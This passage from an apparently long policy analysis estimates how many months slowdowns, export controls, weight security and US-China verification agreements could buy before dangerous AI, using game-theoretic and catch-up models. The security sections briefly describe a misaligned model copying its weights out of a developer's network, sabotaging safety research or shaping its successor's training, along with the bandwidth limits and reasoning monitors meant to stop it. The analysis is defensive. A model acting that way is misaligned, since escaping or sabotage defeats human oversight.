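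A rival might be slow to catch up because Chinese progress depends partly on American progress. If US companies built less capable models, Chinese companies would have weaker ones to imitate and fewer new methods to copy. The AI Futures Project adds that the US could speed up again if China were about to take the lead. ChinaTalk concludes that restrictions on compute or on AI-assisted research would shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it. Each further step in capability takes several times more compute, so a US company that lost a large share of its compute would be set back less than one might expect.

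The current gap gives the reply some support. According to ChinaTalk, Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the best US models by about seven months on average. Many of the Chinese models have open weights, which anyone can download and test. But Epoch AI measures the gap from public release dates, and US companies often keep their strongest models in-house for months, so ChinaTalk adds roughly two months to the US lead.

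There is also direct evidence of imitation. In February 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with its models, and attributed about 13 million of them to MiniMax, which focused on coding. ChinaTalk also cites an Alibaba campaign, disclosed in September, that involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and long tasks. These counts show that companies try to learn from US models on a large scale, but they don't measure how many months the companies gain. IFP's estimate of 6.5 months relies on scarce evidence, including distillation experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek.

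China is also closest to the US in coding by AI agents, according to ChinaTalk, and this is the skill most useful for automating AI research. The lead that matters during takeoff could therefore be smaller than the average lead. Chinese companies also make their own discoveries, and a shortage of chips might not prevent this, because Barnett found that many important innovations needed little compute.

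Delaying releases would protect the US lead better than restricting research. If Chinese companies gain six months by imitating US models, and US companies hold each model back six months longer, Chinese companies lose about six months of fresh models to learn from. But US companies would keep developing models at the same speed, so a release delay doesn't give anyone more time before a dangerous model exists. ChinaTalk suggests combining release delays with limits on compute or on AI-assisted research, which do slow development.

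The objection also assumes that China would race whatever the US did. Carlsmith gives an example in which extinction is 50 percent likely if your country rushes to build superintelligence first, 60 percent if a competitor does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You have reason to rush if the competitor does, but if it doesn't, rushing raises the risk of extinction by 40 percentage points, which could easily outweigh the advantage of winning. Each side's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, and a government that assumes the other will race may help cause a race.

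It is unclear what Chinese leaders expect. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development. The AI Futures Project thinks China might follow a US slowdown because China also wants AI to be safe. Lifland proposes that the US pause as soon as possible, partly to show China it is serious. If negotiations then failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the US resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

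### What chip export controls add

The US has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Amodei supports restrictions on both chips and chipmaking equipment. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies have a substantial lead in compute and mainly need to avoid squandering it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists preserving the compute advantage first among the obvious ways to stay ahead.

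IFP calculates that the compute advantage gives a lead of about 13 months before imitation reduces it. Export controls help maintain that advantage, but it is unclear how much of it they explain, since US companies also spend heavily on chips. The 16-fold gap already includes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. ChinaTalk notes that this access might soon be cut off, which would widen the gap, whereas successful smuggling would narrow it.

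Hardware controls add less time once the leader has stopped. In Gan's scenario, slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 13.5, which would require removing about 44 percent of its research compute under the square-root relation. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity instead lengthens the catch-up time to 13.3 months. Relaxing the controls has a similar effect in the other direction. In the simpler formula, doubling the follower's research compute shortens the catch-up time to about ten months. Halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9 months, so better protection against theft and imitation could gain more time than these hardware restrictions.

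A government that widened its lead might still choose not to slow down. Qian found in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that nobody in Washington could say clearly how far ahead would be far enough, although officials and others there often argue that stricter export controls would make the US more comfortable with slowing down. This uncertainty would also make a slowdown hard to sustain. Under the catch-up formula and the figures above, more than two thirds of the visible gap would be gone six months into a halt. A government that watched only the gap might then resume development, even though its rival would need another six months to catch up.

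## How much time does securing model weights buy?

A leader might have a year before a rival catches up, but only if nobody steals its best model in the meantime. A thief who copies the weights avoids almost all the cost of development. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the US research organisation RAND, cited training costs of $78 million and nearly $200 million for two leading models of the time. Running such a model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

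Better security can gain time in two ways. It can make it harder for a misaligned model to copy itself onto computers that its developer does not control, so the model would have to be more capable to escape. It can also keep rivals from stealing the model, so a leading developer that slows down keeps its lead for longer. Neither effect slows the developer's own research, so stronger models still arrive on the same dates, and a longer lead gives people more time to respond only if the developer uses it to slow down.

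### Five levels of security, and where developers stand

RAND interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop. The example protections come from RAND for levels 1 to 4 and, for level 5, from *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft written with security staff from AI companies and government.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of protections |
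|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, regular software updates |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, sensitive access logged |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and the company's own insiders | Few people with access, software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| 4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
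| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | No connection to outside networks, shielded buildings, chips that decrypt the weights only internally |

Thiergart and colleagues compare a level 5 attack to an operation by 1,000 specialists working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. RAND's experts largely agreed about what weaker attackers can do but disagreed more about what states can do, so the judgments behind the upper levels are less certain.

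No public audit shows which level companies have reached. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 newsletter post, gives one writer's assessment that the leading developers are broadly at level 3. Anthropic has some protections of the kind level 4 requires. It allows only approved programs to run on certain systems, and it limits outgoing data, though with network settings rather than hardware.

Simpler safeguards have also failed. In April 2026, on the day Anthropic began a limited release of its Mythos Preview model, an unauthorised group reached the model through access Anthropic had given a contractor. Using a model gives an intruder much less than having its weights would, but the episode does not suggest that Anthropic could withstand an attack by a determined state.

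A later Institute for Progress (IFP) essay, written by the same people as the RAND report, says the US would be "years away" from protecting its models against hostile states, even if national security depended on it tomorrow. They knew of no facility that could both make full use of the most advanced AI and defend it against a state's top-priority operations. If they are right, a plan that relies on a 12-month halt also relies on China not prioritizing theft of the leading model.

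### Why level 5 takes years to prepare

The group behind the draft standard wants companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. Even that may be too late. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that AI will probably automate much of AI research before any company reaches level 5, without a change of course. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now expect an AI that can take over AI research to arrive in 2027.

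Activating level 5 takes six months, which is also long compared with the takeoff period. On Gan's 18-month path, a company that began activation at the midpoint of the capability range, in month 15, would finish in month 21, three months after the takeoff period ends. To have level 5 in place by the midpoint, it would have to decide by month 9, when capability is only about 0.18. The six-month figure applies only if the slow preparations are already complete.

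Chips may need the longest lead time. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that block the host computer's access to their memory, prove their identity and run only authorised code. Manufacturers must include these features before they send a design to the factory, and developing them takes years. Current chips still have gaps. For instance, memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the security features of a separate processor.

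Buildings are also hard to convert. Walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken enclosure, with shielding to block signals that leak from the equipment. Specially vetted staff may enter the protected areas with just a colleague, but everyone else needs an escort. A private company may be unable to investigate its employees thoroughly enough without government help or new legal powers. It must also check its suppliers and their suppliers.

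Nobody can estimate how long it will take to prepare for some problems, because no adequate solution exists. Companies cannot yet reliably detect malicious material hidden in outside data, and the draft leaves open whether anyone can secure long-distance links between data centres against a capable state. If nobody can, companies would have to move large amounts of data on encrypted drives, which might rule out training one model at several sites. Level 5 could therefore slow research as a side effect, and its rules also forbid staff to write and test code interactively on the machines that hold the weights.

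The Institute for Progress essay recommends developing the necessary tools now without yet requiring companies to use all of them. This approach would not slow AI development. The government could first build small secure facilities that run models but do not train them. These could secure a model found to be dangerous only after training. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

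A company can also start by securing the models that most need protection. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends stronger security, with a goal of at least level 4, for risky internal models, including versions without safeguards and models that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Nobody has estimated how many months this would save, but upgrading a few systems should take less time than upgrading the whole company.

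### What the barriers do about a misaligned model

The most direct protection against escape is a physical limit on how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights. In 2024, RAND estimated that the weights of leading models take up terabytes. If a model takes up two terabytes and the hardware lets out 5.5 gigabytes a day, copying all of it out takes a year. The limit works even if nobody notices the attempt, and a more capable model cannot make the connection faster. On Gan's path, a transfer that started at the midpoint would finish in month 27, long after the takeoff period.

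Those sizes and rates are illustrative. The draft standard has each company set its own limit, and assumes that the weights are much larger than the output that has to leave for ordinary work. A company with thousands of AI researchers may need to let out far more than 5.5 gigabytes a day. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results before they leave, for example by removing the model's written reasoning from its answers. Monitors that read this reasoning would then have to run inside the protected area. The limit applies only to the network connection, so the company still has to control drives and the people who carry them.

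Securing the weights does little to stop a model that misbehaves inside the company's network. Under the draft standard, AI models may still write and run research experiments in confined parts of that network, where a misaligned model could try to sabotage safety research or influence the training of its successor. The draft treats this as an insider threat, but its first version contains no measures specifically for misaligned AI. Many defences against spies would also help here, such as separating systems and requiring two people to approve sensitive actions. Still, securing the weights buys time mainly if a model would need a copy outside the company to escape human control, and monitoring is still needed to catch misbehaviour inside it.

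### Why methods are harder to protect than weights

A rival that cannot steal a model may still learn how to build one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, examines how to protect the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. It cites an estimate that better methods halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. It warns that theft could "compress years of AI progress" for an adversary.

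A company can keep its weights on a few guarded machines, but its methods are spread across code, documents, messages and the memories of its staff. An important idea may be short enough to pass on in conversation, and an employee can give one away at a conference without meaning to. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered leaks through people and careless procedures highly feasible even for the weakest class of attacker.

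RAND therefore defines five separate levels for protecting methods, which supplement the protection of the weights. The central principle is compartmentalisation, which gives each person and system access only to the information needed for the work. The lowest two levels consist mostly of good practice that many leading developers may already follow. Level 3 adds formal classification of secrets, insider-threat programmes and divided networks. Levels 4 and 5 may require isolated workplaces, government-standard vetting and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

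Such restrictions probably disrupt research more than protecting weights does, because they affect nearly everything researchers do. They could also make danger signs harder to notice, since fewer employees would see enough of a project to recognise that something was wrong. And they conflict with some of the safety measures already discussed. For example, the AI Futures Project's compute floors would require companies to publish their safety research with nearly all the code, and rivals could learn from it too.

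Stealing methods closes the gap more slowly than stealing a model, because the rival still has to train its own. If efficiency triples each year, six months of progress in methods is equivalent to having about 1.7 times as much compute, which is a modest gain against a leader with 16 times the compute. But the methods also help the rival train later models, while a stolen model becomes outdated if the leader continues. The rival can also infer some methods from stolen weights, so protecting the weights protects some of the methods too.

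### How many months less diffusion would add

The catch-up formula can be used to estimate roughly how much time this protection buys. The table starts from the same six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time as before, and shows the effect of reducing diffusion when the halt begins, with the follower's own research unchanged.

| Reduction in diffusion | Catch-up time, months | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
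| None | 12.0 | – |
| One quarter | 13.8 | 1.8 |
| Half | 16.3 | 4.3 |
| Three quarters | 20.6 | 8.6 |
| All | 29.5 | 17.5 |

These figures are calculated from an illustrative model, and nobody has measured how much any security measure reduces diffusion. In the model, closing a route gains more time when fewer others remain open. Removing the first quarter of diffusion gains less than two months, while removing the last quarter gains almost nine. A leader that protects its weights but lets its methods leak may therefore gain little time.

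Gan's fuller model gives smaller gains. Halving diffusion raises the catch-up time to 14.9 months, and solving his equations with no diffusion gives about 20 months, instead of the 29.5 from the simpler calculation. The gains are smaller because the follower's compute keeps growing while the leader waits, which speeds up the follower's research and makes it less dependent on copying. Halving diffusion also lowers the global probability of catastrophe in Gan's scenario from 29 to 18 percent, if the leader spends the longer pause on safety research. About seven of these 11 percentage points come from the extra months of pause. Gan does not model what the protection would cost or whether it is feasible.

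Theft of the leading model closes the whole gap at once. If it happens three months into a halt, the lead lasts three months plus the time the thief needs to get the model running. If thieves had a 5 percent chance of success each month, the leader would keep its lead for an average of nine months of a halt instead of 12. At 10 percent, the average would be about seven. Even at 5 percent, halving diffusion would add only two months to the average, because a longer halt gives thieves more time. These probabilities are illustrative, since no one has published a reliable estimate.

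After a theft, the leader would still have more compute than the thief. If the thief had a sixteenth as much, the leader could keep pace by spending about 3 percent of its compute on capability research. The leader could therefore still advance slowly, but would fall behind if it stopped this research entirely. Two programmes would also now have a dangerous model, and one of them might have weaker safeguards.

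### Slowing down while improving security

A leader might slow down now to improve its security, hoping for a longer lead later. But slowing down also shortens the time rivals need to catch up, so the plan works only if better security adds more time than the slowdown removes.

In the simple model, if the leader slows to 60 percent of its previous speed and diffusion continues as before, the gap eventually halves and the catch-up time falls from 12 months to about eight. If the leader instead halves diffusion on the day it slows down, the gap stays the same and the catch-up time rises to about 16 months. With diffusion halved, the leader could slow to 45 percent of its previous speed and still have 12 months in the long run. So the plan can work, but only with a large reduction in diffusion.

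Delay in installing the protections removes much of their benefit. If installation takes a year, the catch-up time falls to about nine months by the time they are ready. It then returns to just under 12 months and takes another year to reach about 14. Chips and buildings for level 5 could take longer to put in place. A leader would do better to secure its models first and slow down afterwards, unless signs of danger force it to act sooner.

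If the leader stops completely, it cannot widen the capability gap, and better security only makes the follower take longer to close it. These calculations also assume that each side's own research proceeds at a constant speed, which is unlikely during takeoff.

### Imitation and open models

Even perfect security for weights and methods would leave one large route open, because customers can study a model's outputs. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, a body supported by the leading AI companies, explained the problem to a congressional subcommittee in June 2026. Meserole (2026) warned in *The AI Security Landscape* that training on a model's outputs can transfer its capabilities without its safeguards.

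If imitation accounts for half of diffusion, blocking every other route would raise the catch-up time to only about 16 months, or 15 in Gan's fuller model. IFP's estimate for Chinese companies suggests that imitation's share could be large, though the evidence is scarce.

A company can make imitation harder by limiting how much each account can query its model, a measure RAND includes at level 3. But imitators may use many accounts, and a strict limit would also hinder ordinary customers. Releasing models later would work better, but it would cost revenue and give outsiders less to examine. It would also remove the early public release that the research-model lag encourages. Under that rule, rivals could start imitating a new model up to nine months before its developer could use it to build the next one.

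Once a company publishes a model's weights, RAND notes, securing particular copies no longer has any value. The developer can't withdraw the copies or make everyone who runs them keep the safeguards. Meserole adds that when an imitator openly releases its model, malicious users of all kinds also gain the capabilities it copied.

Even a leader that never publishes its weights can lose time when other developers publish theirs. If Chinese companies keep publishing models that are about seven months behind the best US ones, securing a US model keeps its level of capability out of general reach for only about seven months after its release. During a US halt, that protection would end for everyone once an open model matched the leader's best released model, though security would still protect any stronger model the leader had kept in-house.

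## How much longer could an international agreement hold progress back?

A country that slows down alone has about a year before its rival catches up, and better security adds only months. If the rival accepts the same limits, the gap stops closing, and neither has to speed up again to protect its position. How long the slowdown lasts then depends on how long both governments keep to the agreement and how well each can check that the other is complying.

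An agreement that also binds the rival adds little in the first year. In Gan's scenario, a 12-month joint pause at the Automated Coder, with safety research continuing, leaves a 27 percent global probability of catastrophe, compared with 29 percent if only the leader pauses. But a joint pause can last longer, and the probability falls to 7 percent after 24 months and 2.3 percent after 36. These figures assume that both countries comply and that neither poses further danger once one of them completes its takeoff. Without the second assumption, a 24-month joint pause leaves a probability of 79 percent.

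Like a pause by a single company, a joint pause delays dangerous AI by less than its own length if the supply of chips keeps growing. After a 36-month pause, the leader in Gan's scenario completes its takeoff in month 39.6 instead of month 18, a delay of 21.6 months.

### What the main proposals would do

The most detailed proposal is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040 Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario published in July 2026. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. That ten-year delay is part of the scenario, not an estimate of what a treaty would achieve.

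In *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, the US and China reach the deal in 2029. Each declares its chips, and the whole world temporarily stops training new models. Training resumes under a regime called Total Research Transparency, which requires leading companies to publish their algorithms and give others access to their models, though not the weights. Both countries then raise a common ceiling on capabilities. In 2035 they pause at the level of top human experts and use these AIs to work on alignment, before restarting in 2040.

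Since METR's report on Anthropic, the group's own forecasters have thought that top-expert-dominating AI could well arrive before 2028, so a deal in 2029 might come after the takeoff period it was supposed to slow.

Ryan Greenblatt had already used the name Plan A in 2025 for the most favourable of his four levels of political support. His Plan A assumes enough international cooperation to gain about ten years. It describes how much time safety researchers could plan on having and does not set dates for a pause and a restart. The two plans' similar length is not independent evidence that ten years are achievable.

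The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, proposes a halt with no set end date. An international agreement would restrict large training runs and dangerous research until people could develop superintelligence safely. The institute accepts that countries would forgo some benefits of AI, that the US would give up its lead, and that inspections could expose sensitive information, but it considers a race to superintelligence worse.

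The AI Futures Project takes seriously the idea of a long, complete stop, which it calls Plan S. One *AI 2040* author wrote that it might even be better than Plan A. Stopping completely is better if the deal is stable and stronger models would add more danger than they would help with safety research. The group suspects that even a well-run Plan S would collapse within about a decade, and it would rather use that time to make progress on alignment.

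Some people want a similar deal with much tighter limits on chips. In the comments on the group's announcement, a contributor to the project gave a personal estimate that heavily restricting the supply of compute could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. That is longer than Plan A's delay because Plan A involves building many new data centres and relies on inspecting them.

### How long a violator would need

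Another proposal would pause progress at a level low enough that a country that broke the agreement would need two to three years to reach dangerous capability. This period, called breakout time, would give the other side time to notice and respond.

On Gan's 18-month path, if top-expert-dominating AI is the dangerous level, countries would have to stop six months before the Automated Coder for a breakout time of two years, and 18 months before it for three. The next table, calculated from Gan's equations, assumes that the violator has the leader's full compute and advances at full speed. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause.

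| Start of the pause | Breakout time at the start, months | After one year of pause | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months before the Automated Coder | 36.0 | 26.0 | 17.5 |
| 6 months before | 24.0 | 15.9 | 9.7 |
| At the Automated Coder | 18.0 | 11.2 | 6.5 |

After two years, even the earliest pause provides less than two years of breakout time. If the agreement also froze the number of chips, and the violator could not quickly add more, breakout from the Automated Coder would take the 31.7 months calculated earlier, however long the pause had lasted. With a chip freeze, a later pause could therefore meet the two-to-three-year target.

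Plan A pauses AI development at a much higher level of capability. In its scenario without a deal, only two months pass between top-expert-dominating AI and superintelligence. A country that seized its data centres during the pause could therefore reach superintelligence very quickly, so Plan A has to ensure that neither country can use many chips without the other knowing.

### The temptation to cheat

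Gan examines whether two self-interested governments would keep such an agreement. Each can pause AI development or secretly advance it. In the model, survival is worth 1 to each country and control over the future is worth another 4, which the countries split equally unless only one advances. The probability of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Gan then subtracts 0.8 for advancing or 0.2 for pausing. If both pause, each country's payoff is 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same method gives the other payoffs.

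| A country's own choice | Payoff if the other pauses | Payoff if the other advances |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Advance | 3.2 | 1.0 |

In Gan's model, both countries do better if they pause together than if they race. But each gains by advancing its AI regardless of what the other does, so without monitoring they race. Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values assigned to survival and control, and the other national figures are also illustrative.

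Monitoring changes the calculation if a country that discovers cheating in time restarts its own programme. The cheater then receives 1.0 instead of 3.2. If p is the probability of discovery in time, cheating is no better than cooperating when

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

which requires p to be at least 32 percent. The time available for discovery is the period before the cheater catches up, w months. If monitoring would produce on average m discoveries a month while a country cheats, then

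p = 1 − e^(−m × w)

and a probability of 32 percent requires m × w = 0.383. A shorter period therefore needs more intensive monitoring.

Cooperation gains each country 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, and in Gan's model monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, so each would accept at most m = 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556. That much monitoring deters cheating only if a cheater would need at least w = 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.9 months to catch up. If a cheater can catch up faster, monitoring strong enough to deter it would reduce each country's payoff by more than cooperation adds.

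Deterrence in this sense is weak protection. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Catching 90 percent of attempts within a year would take six times as much monitoring as deterrence requires at the start, and would cost each country 5.2, far more than the 1.5 it gains. The agreement therefore depends on governments weighing the odds as Gan does, and a reckless government would probably get away with cheating.

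### Why the time to respond shrinks

During the pause, the follower stays the same distance behind in capability, but it keeps adding chips. After a year it has four times as many, so its own research runs twice as fast. It can still copy as much from the leader as before, because the capability gap has not changed. If it starts cheating after one year, it catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. If it starts after two years, it catches up in 5.7 months.

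| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time, months | Monitoring needed (m) | Each country's payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. Gan's agreement holds until month 18.9, when catch-up time falls to the critical 6.9 months. A government that watched only the capability gap would see no change before then.

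Gan also calculates how this date moves under other assumptions.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do matched, verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
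| The follower has as much compute as the leader, still six months behind | never |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperating safer but not cheating. In Gan's model, lowering the probability of catastrophe under a joint pause from 10 to 6.8 percent raises the value of cooperating to 2.6. Countries will then pay for more monitoring, and a cheater has more to lose.

With monitoring at half the cost, the agreement does not break down in month 31.8. After that month, a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart, which the example sets at the end of a 36-month pause. At full cost, a 36-month takeoff period delays the breakdown only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

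The main example assumes that the leader's ability to cheat stays constant. For instance, the follower has 12 months to answer a secret American advance, no matter how many chips the US has added. If that period also shrinks as the US adds chips, and 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation ends in month 12.4.

Plan A's second pause lasts 60 months, which would take it far beyond any of these dates. Gan's results do not rule it out, because he models a pause that begins at a lower capability and assumes that compute keeps growing. But they indicate that a longer pause would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on chips.

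### When cheating would not decide the outcome

Gan's dates assume that overtaking the paused leader is valuable in itself, perhaps because the cheater can use its temporary advantage before either country reaches top-expert-dominating AI. This assumption might be wrong. On Gan's own path, if the follower cheats from the first day and the leader stays paused for 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader but then has nobody to copy from and far less compute than the leader. The leader restarts on schedule and still completes its takeoff first, in month 39.6. If only finishing first mattered, the follower's cheating would not be decisive and the payoff of 3.2 would not apply.

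The dates also depend on how dangerous governments think a race would be. The payoffs use a 40 percent probability of catastrophe in a race, half the figure in Gan's own scenario. At 80 percent, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. The rival could foresee this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After about six months of joint safety research, a race would be survivable enough that the leader could credibly threaten to restart it. At the usual cost of monitoring, cooperation then holds only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

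If full-speed development carries a lower probability of catastrophe, 25 percent, the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only a few days, or until month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. The 18.9-month figure is therefore best read as an example of how such an agreement can expire, not as a prediction of how long a real one would last.

### What inspectors would have to check

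Inspectors need to confirm that declared data centres do only what the agreement allows, and that no country has a large stock of undeclared chips. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) identifies computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, partly because developers of frontier AI need it.

Chips are also comparatively easy to find. *Introducing Plan A*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), describes how the US and China would take joint control of the few companies and factories that make chips. They would use customer records to trace chips already sold, most of which are in data centres the size of small cities. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. They would move these to licensed sites, where each country's auditors could inspect the other's work. Alexander helped write parts of the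 plan and has recommended grants for the verification technology, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

Some checks could begin at once because they need no new technology. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that international inspectors count chips and install security cameras to make sure the chips stay in place. Governments would have to let the inspectors in, and the cameras would not show whether a chip is answering customers' questions or training a new model.

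Inspectors do not yet have the tools to check that. Existing international proposals rely on chips that record their own use, cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, and ways to inspect work without exposing secrets. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), these "do not yet exist at governance grade". Alexander expects the monitoring technology in Plan A to take one to two years to prepare. If preparation began at the Automated Coder on Gan's 18-month path, one year of it would end with capability at 0.29, and two years would end after the takeoff period.

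Plan A's temporary stop on training is meant to cover part of this delay. A rule that data centres may only run existing models is simpler to check than a rule about which research is safe, but both governments would still have to act before the better tools exist. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, recommends starting work on research and state policy now to reduce the cost of later inspections and the security concerns they raise. Halving the cost adds almost 13 months in Gan's model, so this preparation could matter as much as the treaty's terms.

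The equipment may be cheap. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that it would initially cost less than $10 billion and add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. Gan's monitoring cost of 27 has no unit of currency, so it can't be compared with these figures. His model also leaves out the security risk of letting a rival inspect one's data centres, which might deter governments more than the price of the equipment.

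### What a country could do with hidden chips

A country might keep the untraced 1.5 percent of its chips for a secret project. Alexander reports the AI Futures Project's calculation that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion that gave the country a decisive advantage. Gan's equations give a similar result under different assumptions. A project that started at the Automated Coder with 1.5 percent of the leading country's compute, and used all of it for research, would need about 15 years to reach top-expert-dominating AI. With 5 percent it would need about eight years, and with 10 percent about six. These times assume that the project can't add chips or get stronger models from outside.

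Catching up with a paused rival is easier. If Gan's follower could use only 1.5 percent of its compute in secret but still copied from the leader as before, it would need about two years to catch up instead of one, according to the formula used earlier. That is longer than in Gan's game, where the follower can secretly run its entire programme. The time needed would not shrink as the pause went on, because the secret project could not add chips. Even imperfect inspections of compute would therefore remove much of the pressure in Gan's model.

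The largest danger is a secret project that obtains the weights of a much stronger model. If it stole a top-expert-dominating AI, it could skip the slow part of the path to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's default scenario, the remaining step takes two months at full compute. With 1.5 percent of that compute, it would take about a year under Gan's square-root relation, if that relation still held at such capabilities. The AI Futures Project opposes publishing the weights of frontier models for this reason.

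*AI 2040*'s modelling of secret projects is uncertain in other ways too. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that team members had different intuitions and that substantial uncertainty remains. The modelling could also overestimate what secret projects could achieve. One commenter on the plan pointed out that chips may wear out after about five years, which would make a project lasting more than a decade difficult without a secret supply of new ones.

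### Could secret research defeat limits on chips?

Inspectors who count chips cannot measure progress in algorithms. In the same discussion, a critic argued that Plan A leaves researchers free to find and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware. If someone did, limits on giant data centres would no longer gain any time. The critic would restrict the publication of AI research, as governments have done for research on nuclear weapons and some radar technology.

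The AI Futures Project replied that such restrictions would make it harder for the public to judge the risks and check companies' safety arguments, though the person who wrote the reply was open to them if they gained enough political support. Another participant said that keeping discoveries between the two governments might make the agreement less stable, because each would know about an efficient algorithm and could run it in secret.

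Plan A tries to slow algorithmic research by requiring companies to publish their discoveries, which makes the research less profitable. It also steers progress toward larger training runs, which inspectors can see. Critics answered that the first company to use an idea still benefits and that many researchers want to publish. A member of the AI Futures Project has since conceded on a podcast that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation rather than transparency. One sceptic doubted that regulation could slow algorithmic progress more than twofold, because agencies would take months to react to each new technique while companies copied it.

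The strength of this objection depends on how many important discoveries need large amounts of compute. The evidence described earlier suggests that a secret group with few chips could probably discover useful methods but might not be able to exploit them.

Checking research directly would mean monitoring people as well as machines. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that governments could misuse verification methods and that work on these methods could show people how to evade them. A research ban could still gain time without stopping every discovery, but it would need to delay the efficient algorithm until people have finished the safety work the pause was meant for.

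### How long governments would keep to it

Arms control agreements have varied widely in how long they lasted. Alexander notes that the START treaties on US and Russian nuclear weapons lasted a few decades, until Russia's war in Ukraine strained them. The last one was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. A future AI agreement could resemble either, and Gan's model does not include changes of government or wars.

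If the agreement collapsed, countries could begin racing immediately, with more chips than before. To reduce that danger, Plan A would let each country destroy the other's advantage. China would build its new data centres in Canada, and the US would build its own in Mongolia. If the deal ended, each country would destroy its chips abroad before the other could seize them. The AI Futures Project calls this Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's authors, accepts that the large build-out makes sense only if this destruction is reliable, inspections work, and secret projects are a serious threat.

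One commenter proposed a more drastic agreement without the build-out, in which both sides would destroy many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. The commenter estimated that if the agreement then collapsed, rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again might take another 10 to 20 years. A member of the AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but saw secret projects as a weakness. A secret project with 100,000 chips would matter little in a world full of inspected data centres, but could give its owner a great advantage if nobody else had chips.

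Governments would also have to want an agreement. Alexander thinks China might accept one because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. A commenter objected that a deal could be good for China and still reduce the power of the leaders who have to sign it. The reply was that losing the race to the US would threaten those leaders more.

Gan's model shows why the agreement's terms would matter. When the leader expects to win 55 percent of control in a race, cooperation ends in month 10.8, because the follower gains less from cooperating. But Gan assumes the follower gets the same smaller share under the agreement as it would expect from a race. Alexander's argument requires a deal that offers China more than it could expect from a race, and the US would have to be willing to give up the difference. The AI Futures Project expects strong opposition from the leading US companies,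 and Rodriguez and Cox report that the people who wrote Plan A put the chance of it or something like it happening at 5 to 20 percent.

The US and China have begun to talk about AI. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the US announced on 25 September 2026 a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If each side used the channel to report its own incidents, the other could notice a danger sign sooner. The dialogue would hold progress back only if it led to limits on compute and to inspectors who could count the chips.

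## When is a slowdown worth most, and can the gains be added together?

An extra month soon after the Automated Coder arrives, while models are still comparatively weak, gives people time to notice a problem and argue about it. Near the end of the takeoff period, an extra month comes when models are most dangerous and perhaps also most useful for safety research. Some measures add many months early on but hardly any near the end.

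### Where the extra months fall

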